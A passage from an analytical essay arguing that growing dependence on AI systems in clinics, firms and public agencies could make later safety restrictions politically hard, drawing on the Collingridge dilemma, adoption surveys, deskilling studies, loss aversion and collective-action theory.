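# How societal dependence on AI makes later safety restrictions politically hard

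## The claim and the terms it rests on

Suppose a regulator finds a serious fault in an AI system that thousands of clinics and small firms use every day to write up their records. The system occasionally leaves out important details, such as a patient's drug allergy. An order to switch it off would stop the errors, but it would also immediately take away a tool that doctors, receptionists and bookkeepers had planned their day around.

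Societal dependence on AI means that workers, firms and public services would be worse off, at least for a time, after losing an AI system than they were before adopting it. Some writers on AI governance expect this dependence to make safety restrictions harder to introduce later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists it among the developments that could leave governments without the option of restraining AI at all. A safety restriction here is a binding limit on building, releasing, using or continuing to run an AI system, meant to prevent harm. Dependants are the people and organisations that would lose out from such a restriction.

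### The five premises

The argument from dependence to political difficulty goes like this:

1. People who use an AI system come to depend on it.
2. A restriction that arrives afterwards imposes losses on identifiable people.
3. Those people object, or firms that speak for them do.
4. Claims of unfairness give the objection force.
5. Officials delay the restriction, weaken it or drop it.

Each premise describes a tendency, so a single counterexample does not refute it. But the claim requires every step to occur in the same case. If each step occurred in four cases out of five, given the steps before it, the whole sequence would occur in only about a third of cases. It is therefore useful to ask what evidence would count against each step.

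People can use a tool without depending on it. If clinics that lost the record-writing tool went back to typing or switched to a rival product, and were working at their old pace within a week, they had not meaningfully depended on it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), by contrast, uses a mathematical model to predict an "asymmetric recovery" after an AI is removed. In its equations, people relearn a skill more slowly the less of it they still have, so a society that has handed a task over completely hardly relearns it at all. Beginners with teachers do learn from nothing, though, and the prediction still needs to be tested.

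A restriction would not cause losses to identifiable people where users had a fallback, meaning a tested way of doing the work without the system. The same would be true where the losses were spread so thinly that nobody could point to their share.

A company's lobbying against a restriction is weak evidence that dependence makes restrictions politically hard. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) observes that technology companies have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal in practice, so they will also oppose rules about systems nobody depends on. Protest from users would be better evidence. If users protested restrictions on widely used systems no more than restrictions on obscure ones, the claim that people object because of what they would lose would be false.

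The premise about fairness is probably the hardest to test, since nearly everyone who loses from a rule calls it unfair. It would fail if officials gave way just as often to objectors who had money or votes but no complaint about who bore the loss. It would also be in doubt if the people harmed by the faulty system, who have a fairness claim of their own, usually won. The final step is the most open to refutation by historical evidence. It would be refuted by a good number of restrictions that took effect on time and at full strength, despite protests from people who relied on what was being restricted.

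### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge made an earlier version of this argument, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

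This is two problems that arise at different times. The information problem comes first, because nobody can foresee what a technology will do once millions of people have adapted to it. By the time people can see what is wrong, they lack the means to change it, which is the power problem. The regulator in the opening example has already found the fault, so only the power problem remains, and the argument about dependence is about that problem.

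Collingridge attributed the late loss of control to entrenchment, in which a technology becomes expensive to change because skills, contracts and other systems have grown up around it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, stress that technologies come to depend on one another, which keeps each on its existing path. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users grow accustomed to the technology and build social practices around it, so changing it loses acceptance as well as money. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, emphasizes groups with an interest in keeping the technology. These obstacles call for different remedies. If a clinic's booking software accepts notes only in the AI tool's format, a programmer can fix that, but a technical fix won't remove opposition from an association of four thousand clinics with a good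 lawyer.

The two problems also overlap. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, when researchers identify a new kind of harm from something already in wide use, sincere scientific disagreement gets mixed up with advocacy by those whom regulation would hurt. The clinics' association may well deny that the missing allergies are a serious fault, or that the tool makes more such errors than tired doctors do, and it may be right. Either way, the regulator has to reargue a question that had seemed settled.

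Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling draw attention to his idea of "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. They also highlight his advice that society should prefer options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance. History also gives some reason for hope. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but control did catch up.

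Liebert and Schmidt complain that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". This vagueness matters for AI because developers release it as a series of models. Thousands of clinics may already be using one model while its developer is still building the successor, so it is late to restrict the first but early to restrict the second. How much power a government has lost depends on which model it wants to restrict, and how.

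### Four kinds of restriction

| Kind of restriction | What it forbids | What present users lose at once |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Creating a new model, or one above a set size or ability | Nothing they already have |
| Limit on release | Offering a finished model to customers or the public | Nothing they already have |
| Limit on particular uses | Applying a model to certain tasks | Those tasks, if they already use it for them |
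| Withdrawal | Continuing to supply a system that people already use | The system itself |

The top and bottom rows differ because of how developers make AI models. In training, which creates a model's abilities, the developer passes enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs are good enough. Engineers call running the finished model inference. The clinic sends a recording, and a computer applies the weights to it and returns a written note. This ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged.

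Training and running a model differ hugely in scale. According to Barnett, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few. The weights are a file, about one terabyte for the largest openly available models. A ban on new training therefore halts work at a small number of very large sites and leaves finished models in place. The clinic's tool would keep working under such a ban, but the clinic would lose it if the model were withdrawn. Barnett concludes that a regime for restraining AI should ideally let existing systems keep running, because this reduces both the material losses and the political difficulty.

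A training limit does hurt some people. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and some patients would have done better with a model that now will not exist. But those patients cannot know who they are, and the argument depends on people knowing what they have lost. More seriously, a limit on training can also become a loss for present users. Inspectors have to be able to tell training from running. If governments do not trust the monitoring, Barnett writes, they may as a last resort power down the chips altogether, which stops both. And if a dangerous model already exists, a ban on training its successors does not contain it, so someone also has to monitor or stop its use.

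Recent proposals to "pace" AI mostly concern new models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified level of capability. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more for the first stage of training the next model. Anthropic chose the delay, so it is not a binding restriction, but a law imposing the same delay would also leave customers with the models they already had.

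Some proposals would also limit release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would let the government "block or deter" developers from deploying a model if the danger of a catastrophe is substantial. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this approach with a plan from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under which the evaluator could not block a deployment. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Reversing a release is politically much harder than blocking one. Blocking disappoints people who were waiting for a product, while a reversal a year later takes the product away from people who have come to depend on it.

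Limits on particular uses vary most in what they take away. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes the European Union's AI Act as setting stricter requirements for AI in fields such as employment, health care and education. A Californian law regulates companion chatbots, including their interactions with minors. A rule of this type might stop an employer from sorting job applications with a model but still allow the firm to draft letters with it. Some such rules apply only to developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that set out Anthropic's plans, proposed a legal waiting period before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. Parekh reports that the proposed period is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Few people outside the laboratories would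 notice the wait. Chesterman's review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas mentions another proposed red line, against AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, that seems to be gaining support. It may help that no clinic or small firm depends on that use.

### What "politically hard" means

A restriction can be impossible for technical reasons. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, ordering its developer to withdraw it won't recover the copies. But if the record-writing tool runs on its provider's computers, as commercial products usually do, the provider can turn it off in an afternoon. Barnett separates developments that would obstruct restraint even if everyone agreed on it from those that would prevent the agreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes human dependence in its discussion of why a simple "off switch"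 may not be sufficient. Even if the switch works, officials may be unwilling to use it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the capacity to control a technology into technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. "Politically hard" means that a government has too little of the last, even if it has plenty of the others.

"Hard" is a matter of degree here. A restriction might be delayed by a year, weakened by a list of exemptions, or passed only with a large bill for compensation. To tell whether dependence made a restriction harder to pass, we have to compare it with how the same restriction would have fared before people depended on the system, because a rule that would have failed anyway is no evidence about dependence.

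Political difficulty also does not settle whether a restriction is a good idea. Suppose that switching off the record-writing tool for a month would lead to more missed allergies than leaving it on with a prominent warning. A regulator who then holds back has made the right decision, and the clinics that objected have helped their patients. Barnett thinks that the risks of continuing AI development would probably outweigh the immediate losses from restraint, but a reader can reject that judgment and still accept all five premises. It is troubling when switching the tool off would be better on balance, including for patients, but it stays on because the clinics can say what they would lose, while the patients whom the next error will harm do not yet know that it will affect them.

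## How dependence differs from use, and how far it has gone

The argument's first premise is that people who use an AI system come to depend on it. Surveys can easily count users, but dependence is harder to measure because it concerns how people would manage without the system, and most users still have access to it.

### Output before, during and after

Call a user's output before adopting a tool A, their output with the tool B, and their output just after losing it C. Then:

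- the benefit of the tool is B − A
- the withdrawal loss is B − C
- dependence is A − C

Suppose a bookkeeper processes 100 invoices a day. She adopts an AI system that reads each invoice and fills in the ledger, and her output rises to 150. When the provider withdraws the system, she manages only 80. The benefit was 50 invoices a day and the withdrawal loss is 70, so her dependence is the difference, 20.

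The withdrawal loss always equals the benefit plus the dependence, here 50 plus 20, so someone can lose a lot without having been dependent at all. If the bookkeeper had gone straight back to 100 invoices, she would still be doing 50 fewer than the week before, and she might well complain. But she would be no worse off than if she had never used the product. She could have avoided losing the other 20 invoices only by not adopting it. Dependence can even be negative. A bookkeeper who learned from the system's corrections might manage 110 on her own afterwards.

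C describes only the first days after the loss. If the bookkeeper climbs steadily from 80 back to 100 over fifty working days, her total shortfall against her old pace is about 500 invoices. If she takes five days, it is about 50. Her first-day dependence is the same in both cases, so a figure for dependence means little without a recovery time. The mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* predicts that recovery is slowest for those who have kept the least skill.

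### What pushes output below its old level

The most familiar cause of dependence is loss of skill. A bookkeeper who no longer codes invoices by hand forgets which tax rate applies to each supplier and has to look it up.

A firm can also become dependent on AI even if its workers keep all their skills. Suppose an office has three bookkeepers who each handle 100 invoices a day. With AI, two of them can handle all 300, so when the third retires, the owner does not replace him. If the office then loses the AI, it can handle only 200 invoices a day until the owner finds and trains another bookkeeper.

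Prices adjust to the faster pace too. Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper used to process 100 invoices a day at $2 each, earning $200. After she and her competitors adopt AI, the going rate falls to $1.50, but she processes 150 invoices a day and earns $225. If she loses the tool and goes back to 100 invoices, she earns $150 a day until she can renegotiate her rate. Her dependence is zero when measured in invoices but $50 a day when measured in income. Deadlines have a similar effect. A client who is used to receiving the accounts on the third of the month may have promised them to a bank on the fourth.

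Other software can make a firm more dependent on an AI system. If the firm's payments program accepts only the files that the AI system produces, staff who lose the system may have to type every invoice twice, which they didn't do even before the firm adopted it.

| Invented case | A | B | C | Benefit | Withdrawal loss | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper with faded skills (invoices a day) | 100 | 150 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
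| Bookkeeper with intact skills (invoices a day) | 100 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Office that did not replace a retiree (invoices a day) | 300 | 300 | 200 | 0, but one salary saved | 100 | 100 |
| Bookkeeper whose prices fell (dollars a day) | 200 | 225 | 150 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses game theory to argue that handing work to AI can make sense for each person and still leave the group worse off. Hila calls this condition "sociotechnical lock-in" and models it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating regardless of what the others do, although all of them would prefer more careful checking. Hila also revives the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit their tools. An accountancy firm might stop offering the kinds of advice that its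 AI system handles badly, and later find that nobody on the staff can give that advice.

The paper is theoretical and does not show how common any of this is. But it suggests that the size of a loss depends on who else suffers it. A bookkeeper who alone loses her AI system has to compete at $1.50 with people who still have theirs. If a regulator withdraws the system from all of them, the price may rise again, which would remove part of her dependence, but she would still have to relearn the tax rates she has forgotten.

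### Habit, preference, attachment and suppliers

The bookkeeper may open the AI system every morning out of habit, yet be back at 100 invoices the day after it goes. She may prefer it because it spares her dull typing, even if it makes her no faster. People can also be strongly attached to an AI system when no work is at stake, as were many of the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Habit, preference or attachment might lead someone to object to a restriction, but none of them puts C below A.

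Reliance on one supplier is easy to mistake for dependence on AI, because work stops when the supplier fails. But a firm that cannot function without one company's product may function well on a competitor's after two weeks of switching over. A measure against a single product, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, is therefore a weak test of how much people depend on AI in general, because substitutes remain available. A rule against a whole class of systems would remove those substitutes too.

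Researchers often use the word "dependence" more broadly. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any technology that people build into their routine because it is useful. By that definition, the bookkeeper is dependent as soon as she routinely processes 150 invoices with the system. The paper distinguishes dependence from overreliance, which means trusting a system beyond its abilities, and from addiction, which means compulsive use despite harm. Overreliance makes B misleading. If the bookkeeper approves whatever the system enters, some of her 150 invoices will be wrong, and the count will overstate her benefit.

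Psychologists have also built questionnaires to measure dependence on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. One, the LLM-D12, has separate questions for instrumental dependency (relying on the model to get things done) and relational dependency (relying on it for company). *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the instrumental questions to choose ten participants for a study of people going without LLMs. Scores could run from 6 to 36, and the participants scored between 16 and 30. A content creator who used LLMs more than twenty times a day had the lowest score, while a private English teacher who used them six to ten times a day scored 26. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but these two show that a more frequent user can have a much lower dependence score. Neither frequency of use nor the dependence score measures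 A − C, since nobody recorded what the participants could do before they adopted LLMs.

### How many people and organisations use AI

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's tracking page *Artificial Intelligence*. Only 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but no more than 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup lists. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

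Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports the May results of another national survey, the GenAI Adoption Tracker. The survey found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, but that it accounted for 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them, or a little under an hour per worker in a forty-hour week.

Figures for firms are lower. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share saying yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey ending on 4 October 2026. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%.

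Large firms use AI much more than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six most recent surveys by firm size and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 23.3% of those with one to four. The rate was slightly lower, at 21.1%, among firms with five to nine employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

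The Census figures are hard to compare over time because the question has changed. Until November 2025 it covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, and the figure was about 30% by February 2026. Some of that increase must come from the new wording. Since 19 October 2026 the question has asked about "Super Intelligence", as an executive order requires, so the next comparison may be difficult too.

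Estimates of AI use also depend on whom a survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms and about 41% of workers used AI at the end of 2025. Part of the gap exists because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to use AI than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Some workers also use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it.

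The best evidence on public services comes from official inventories of how agencies use AI. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, of which they had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). It puts the increase over 2024 at 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69%, which implies a different count for 2024, and warns that agencies report inconsistently. FedScoop, a government technology news site, notes that most listed uses are still in pilots or earlier stages, and that NASA's count alone rose by more than 2,000%, to 425.

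Individual departments give a better idea of what the systems do. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, lists 367 AI systems, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). They range from tools that staff use during patient care to systems that help process benefits. The Defense Department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, according to an official audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

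### Why these figures do not measure dependence

The Census survey counts a firm as an AI user if it used AI once in a two-week period. An agency's inventory gives one line each to a chatbot that drafts press releases and a system that sorts disability claims, although claimants would notice only the loss of the second. Adoption figures therefore show that people use AI, but not whether they depend on it.

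Other evidence suggests that most adopters have not yet reorganised around AI. In the Census working paper, which covers November 2025 to January 2026, 57% of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and about two thirds used it only to help with tasks that people still performed. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had led to job cuts. It was therefore still fairly rare for a firm to use AI instead of replacing a retired bookkeeper, although a firm that does this may not think of it as a job cut due to AI.

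*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees are more enthusiastic. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of those in organisations with AI said it had a positive effect on productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

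This makes widespread dependence in the first months of 2026 unlikely, but a tool that leaves output unchanged can still create dependence if its users' skills fade. Averages can also hide a minority of firms that have rebuilt their work around AI. The Census paper found that job cuts were more likely in firms that used AI across more functions and invested more in changing their operations. If dependence is forming, it is most likely in those firms.

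### What happens when people go without

The most direct way to study dependence is to take the tool away. Oh and colleagues asked eleven frequent LLM users in South Korea to stop for four consecutive working days, and dropped one who did not follow the rules. Of the remaining ten, six were students and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and an English teacher. They kept a diary of the times they felt the urge to use an LLM, with at least five entries a day, recording what they had wanted to ask and how they would manage instead. They wrote 200 entries in total, and each then gave an interview of about an hour.

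The participants found the four days frustrating. They underestimated how long tasks would take, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some lowered their standards. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that the emails did not have to be perfect. Others put work off until the study ended. Asking colleagues for help felt like an imposition, although two participants found people more helpful than LLMs when they did ask. Many also reported gains, including a better understanding of their own work and a stronger sense that it was theirs.

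Most of this describes the withdrawal loss, B − C. Web searching provides the best hint that C had fallen below A. Participants remembered it as straightforward, but now found choosing and revising keywords tiring. All ten also said that LLMs had held back their skills, and the junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But the researchers did not test anyone's skills. They argue that these difficulties are better seen as signs that people have reorganised their work around LLMs than as personal failings.

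The study probably understates some losses and overstates others. People can postpone a task for four days, but a permanent withdrawal would force them to do it without an LLM or give it up. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, so the study missed her hardest case. On the other hand, the researchers chose people with high dependence scores, and everyone around them still had LLMs. One participant felt that anyone who did not use them was "the only one losing out", which would not be true if nobody could use them.

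The same student's case shows a gap in the definition. She had never done that kind of coding without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. Her output would be close to zero both before adopting it and after losing it, so A − C would indicate no dependence, which is plainly wrong. For people who learned a job with AI, A has to mean what they would be able to do by now if they had learned it without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers could estimate it from similar people who trained without AI. The same definition of A is needed for firms founded since these tools appeared.

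De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed a larger group of 119 software practitioners in 17 countries, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers asked how a day at work without LLMs would affect them. Forty-five expected slower or harder work, and 35 expected little or no effect, including one who would go back to Google and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Nineteen gave answers that the researchers linked to overreliance. One of these expected not to be much affected and explained, "I would wait until the LLM was available again", which is reasonable for a day but would not work under a ban.

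The survey's multiple-choice answers looked more alarming, with more than half of the respondents saying they often or very often felt restless when they could not use an LLM. When they answered in their own words, only a few mentioned feelings, and far more described extra time and effort. A questionnaire about restlessness may therefore be a poor measure of how badly work would suffer without LLMs. The respondents were not a representative sample of programmers, and people do not always predict accurately how they would cope.

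*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured skill more directly, at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. It compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors had developed a dependence of six percentage points within months.

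The study was observational, however, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors were also still using AI on other days. They may have become less attentive without losing any ability, in which case they might recover quickly once the AI was permanently removed. A result about spotting polyps on a screen also may not carry over to bookkeeping or writing up clinic notes.

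### A hospital that kept its staff

A hospital's radiologists might read 200 scans a day before it adopts AI and 300 a day with it. Suppose the hospital cuts no posts, and every radiologist reads some scans unaided each week to stay in practice. If the AI disappeared, they would go back to reading 200 a day as accurately as before, so the hospital's dependence, measured in scans, is zero.

But the hospital has also signed contracts that commit it to 280 scans a day, including those from nearby clinics. Without AI it falls 80 short a day. After ten working days, 800 patients are waiting for results, and the hospital owes a penalty on each late one. Before AI, it had promised 190 scans a day and delivered them. Losing the AI leaves it worse off than before it adopted the AI, so it does depend on it, because of its contracts rather than its staff.

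The clinics may be worse off. If some of them relied on the contract and let their own radiologists go, the district could read fewer scans than it did before anyone had AI, even though the hospital reads as many as it did then. So anyone measuring dependence has to specify whose output they are measuring.

Keeping the staff still makes a large difference. The radiologists can read the urgent scans first, and the hospital and the clinics can rewrite a contract in an afternoon if they agree, whereas training a new radiologist takes years. But an inspector who tested only the radiologists, without reading the contracts, would overlook the 80 missing scans and conclude that the hospital could safely lose its AI tomorrow.

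## Why losing something people rely on produces opposition

A hospital that loses its AI and falls 80 scans a day behind has a serious problem, but this threatens a safety restriction only if it leads to political pressure. The hospital first has to notice that it is worse off and blame the restriction. It then has to act together with others in the same position, or find someone who will act for them. Finally, their complaint has to reach officials who need their votes or cooperation.

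### Where the sequence can break

Many restrictions are less noticeable than an overnight shutdown. If a regulator makes a provider remove one feature in a routine update, a receptionist may notice only that the mornings have become busier. People may also fail to anticipate a loss. The South Korean volunteers who gave up LLMs for four days underestimated how long their work would take without the tools. Someone who makes the same mistake about a draft rule has little reason to oppose it before it is adopted.

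People who do notice a loss may blame someone other than the regulator. A doctor who loses a record-writing tool because it left out patients' allergies might blame the regulator, the company that sold it, or the manager who bought it. The company has some influence over whom users blame, because it writes the message they see when the tool stops working. It could truthfully write either "unavailable because of new government rules" or "withdrawn after safety errors".

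Even a large and angry group may not matter to officials who don't depend on its votes, such as an independent, unelected regulator or a minister who never expected to win them. But officials sometimes need a group's cooperation more than its votes. For example, inspectors who rely on hospitals to report AI errors voluntarily will hesitate to antagonise those hospitals.

### Loss aversion and the price of a mug

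People tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which psychologists and economists call loss aversion. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) demonstrated this with coffee mugs. In one experiment, the researchers gave mugs to 30 randomly chosen students and none to another 29. At each price from $0 to $9.50, the owners marked whether they would sell and the others marked whether they would buy. The researchers then drew a price at random and carried out the trades agreed to at that price, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

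Chance had decided who got a mug, so the two groups should have valued the mugs about equally, and about half of the mugs, 14 or 15, should have changed hands. The students made only six trades. The median owner wanted at least $5.75, and the median buyer would pay only $2.25.

The researchers ran another experiment to test whether the gap arose because buyers disliked parting with money. They added a third group, called choosers, who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Owners had the same options, since they too would go home with either a mug or the money. But the median owner valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from owners' reluctance to give up something they already had.

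The students had owned their mugs for only a few minutes and had not forgotten any skills or signed any contracts, so loss aversion does not require dependence. Even a bookkeeper who immediately returns to her old pace will probably compare her position with last week's, and losing the extra invoices may bother her more than gaining them pleased her. So when people protest the withdrawal of something, their protest is poor evidence that they depended on it.

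The effect is weaker or absent in some settings. Kahneman and colleagues expected none for goods that people hold only to resell, and buying and selling prices matched in their practice markets for tokens with a fixed cash value. In the mug market, a gap between buying and selling prices remained even after the same students repeated it four or five times. But in similar experiments with sports card traders, published in 2003 and 2004, the economist John List found that experienced traders were much less attached to what they had been given, even when it was a mug or a chocolate bar. It took intensive experience, around eleven or more trades a month, to produce this result.

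A firm that compares AI suppliers every year and treats each one as a budget item may react to a withdrawal much as those traders would, but a doctor who has dictated to the same tool every day for two years probably won't. The experiments don't justify assuming that people value their AI systems at twice what they would pay for them.

### Who organises

People can be upset about a loss without campaigning against it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, even when they would all gain by doing so.

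Suppose a restriction on the record-writing tool would cost 4,000 clinics $5,000 each and the tool's provider $15 million. A $200,000 campaign would have a one in ten chance of stopping it. If the clinics split the bill, each would pay $50 for an expected gain of $500. But a clinic that pays nothing gets the same expected gain if the others pay, and its own $50 hardly changes the odds. Every clinic has a reason to leave the campaign to the others, so they may never run it. The provider's expected gain is $1.5 million, so it would willingly pay the whole $200,000 itself.

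Olson concluded that small groups can often organise themselves, especially when one member has a lot at stake. Large groups usually need compulsion or what he called selective incentives, meaning benefits that go only to those who contribute.

Olson's theory predicts that most clinics and bookkeepers will stay quiet while the provider lobbies. This is a problem for the argument's third premise, that the people who lose from a restriction object or that firms object for them. Technology companies oppose most specific proposals anyway, so the provider's lobbying would not show that dependence had made the restriction harder to pass. Olson's theory also predicts silence from the people the restriction would protect, since the patients at risk from another omitted allergy are even more scattered than the clinics.

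Associations and AI providers can organise users who would not organise themselves. Many clinics already belong to a medical association, which they joined for insurance, training or legal advice. Their dues pay for staff who can lobby against a restriction without first recruiting anyone. Olson described such lobbying as a by-product of the other services. The provider can also organise users, as companies with loyal users have sometimes done. It can contact every customer and draft a letter to the legislature that takes one click to send. When complaining takes almost no effort, the small effect of each complaint no longer deters many users.

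A provider and the users it organises can still be weak allies for each other. An official who receives 10,000 identical letters may conclude that one company wrote them all. The provider's interests may also differ from its users'. It might welcome a rule that removes a rival's product, or drop its campaign once it has a new model to sell, leaving users such as clinics to pay for the switch.

### How arrangements create their own defenders

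Olson largely took groups and their interests as given, while the political scientist Paul Pierson studied how government policies create the groups that later defend them. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he examined how Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher tried to cut social programmes. Both cut less than they had hoped, and Pierson attributed much of this to the programmes' beneficiaries and the organisations that had grown up around them. The large American associations of retired people, for example, became powerful after the country had a public pension, and then defended it. Pensioners would notice the loss from a pension cut, but taxpayers would hardly feel the gain, so the politics of cutting was in large part about avoiding blame.

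AI could create defenders in a similar way. A health service that adopts the record-writing tool needs people to configure it, teach staff to use it and check its notes. After a few years, these people may have an annual conference and a professional society, with an employee who answers government consultations. When a regulator proposes a restriction, the society already has members, money and a mailing list, even though nobody founded it to fight one. This helps to explain how scattered users overcome Olson's problem.

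Pierson's comparison of pensions also suggests that older programs are harder to cut. Thatcher's government made deep cuts to Britain's earnings-related state pension in 1986, when the scheme was eight years old and had paid out relatively little. Reagan had much more trouble cutting America's Social Security, which dated from 1935 and supported tens of millions of people. If so, an AI system that clinics adopted last year should have fewer defenders than one they have built their training around for a decade, even if both have the same number of users.

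The comparison with pensions is imperfect because people plan their lives around a promised pension, whereas either side may be able to end an AI subscription at short notice. Arrangements can also create opponents. For example, doctors who spend their evenings correcting an AI tool's notes may be glad to lose it.

### When the government itself relies on a firm

Political scientists usually distinguish two sources of business power. Firms have structural power because governments want their investment and jobs, and instrumental power because they can lobby. *Institutional Sources of Business Power* (Busemeyer and Thelen, 2020) adds a third, institutional business power, which firms acquire when the state hands public functions over to them. Over time, the state can come to depend on the firms more than they depend on it.

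Suppose a benefits agency pays a company to sort disability claims with AI and lets its own sorting staff go. If a regulator then proposes to suspend the system, the head of the agency will tell the minister how many claimants would be left waiting, so the company hardly has to lobby. Nobody has to organise opposition, because the agency that depends on the system is already part of the government. The claimants don't even have to know that AI sorts their claims.

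This route does not depend on the AI industry's growing political power, since even a small supplier with no lobbyists could have institutional power over a single agency. It is also easier to prevent than users' attachment to a product, because the agency can retain some staff who know how to sort claims, keep its records in a format it controls, and pay a second supplier to be ready to take over. Governments also have more than one interest. The minister who hears about the waiting claimants may also have to answer for those the system wrongly refused.

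Federal AI inventories give little idea of how common such power is, because they do not record whether an agency has kept staff who could do the work without the supplier.

### Milan's ban on polluting cars

Milan is an unusually good place to study how people vote when a rule takes something from them. In July 2018 its mayor, Giuseppe Sala of the centre-left Democratic Party, announced a zone called Area B, where the city would ban the most polluting vehicles on weekdays between 7:30 and 19:30. The zone includes 72% of the city's area and 97% of its residents. Lega, a right-wing populist party, led the opposition and collected signatures to abolish the zone.

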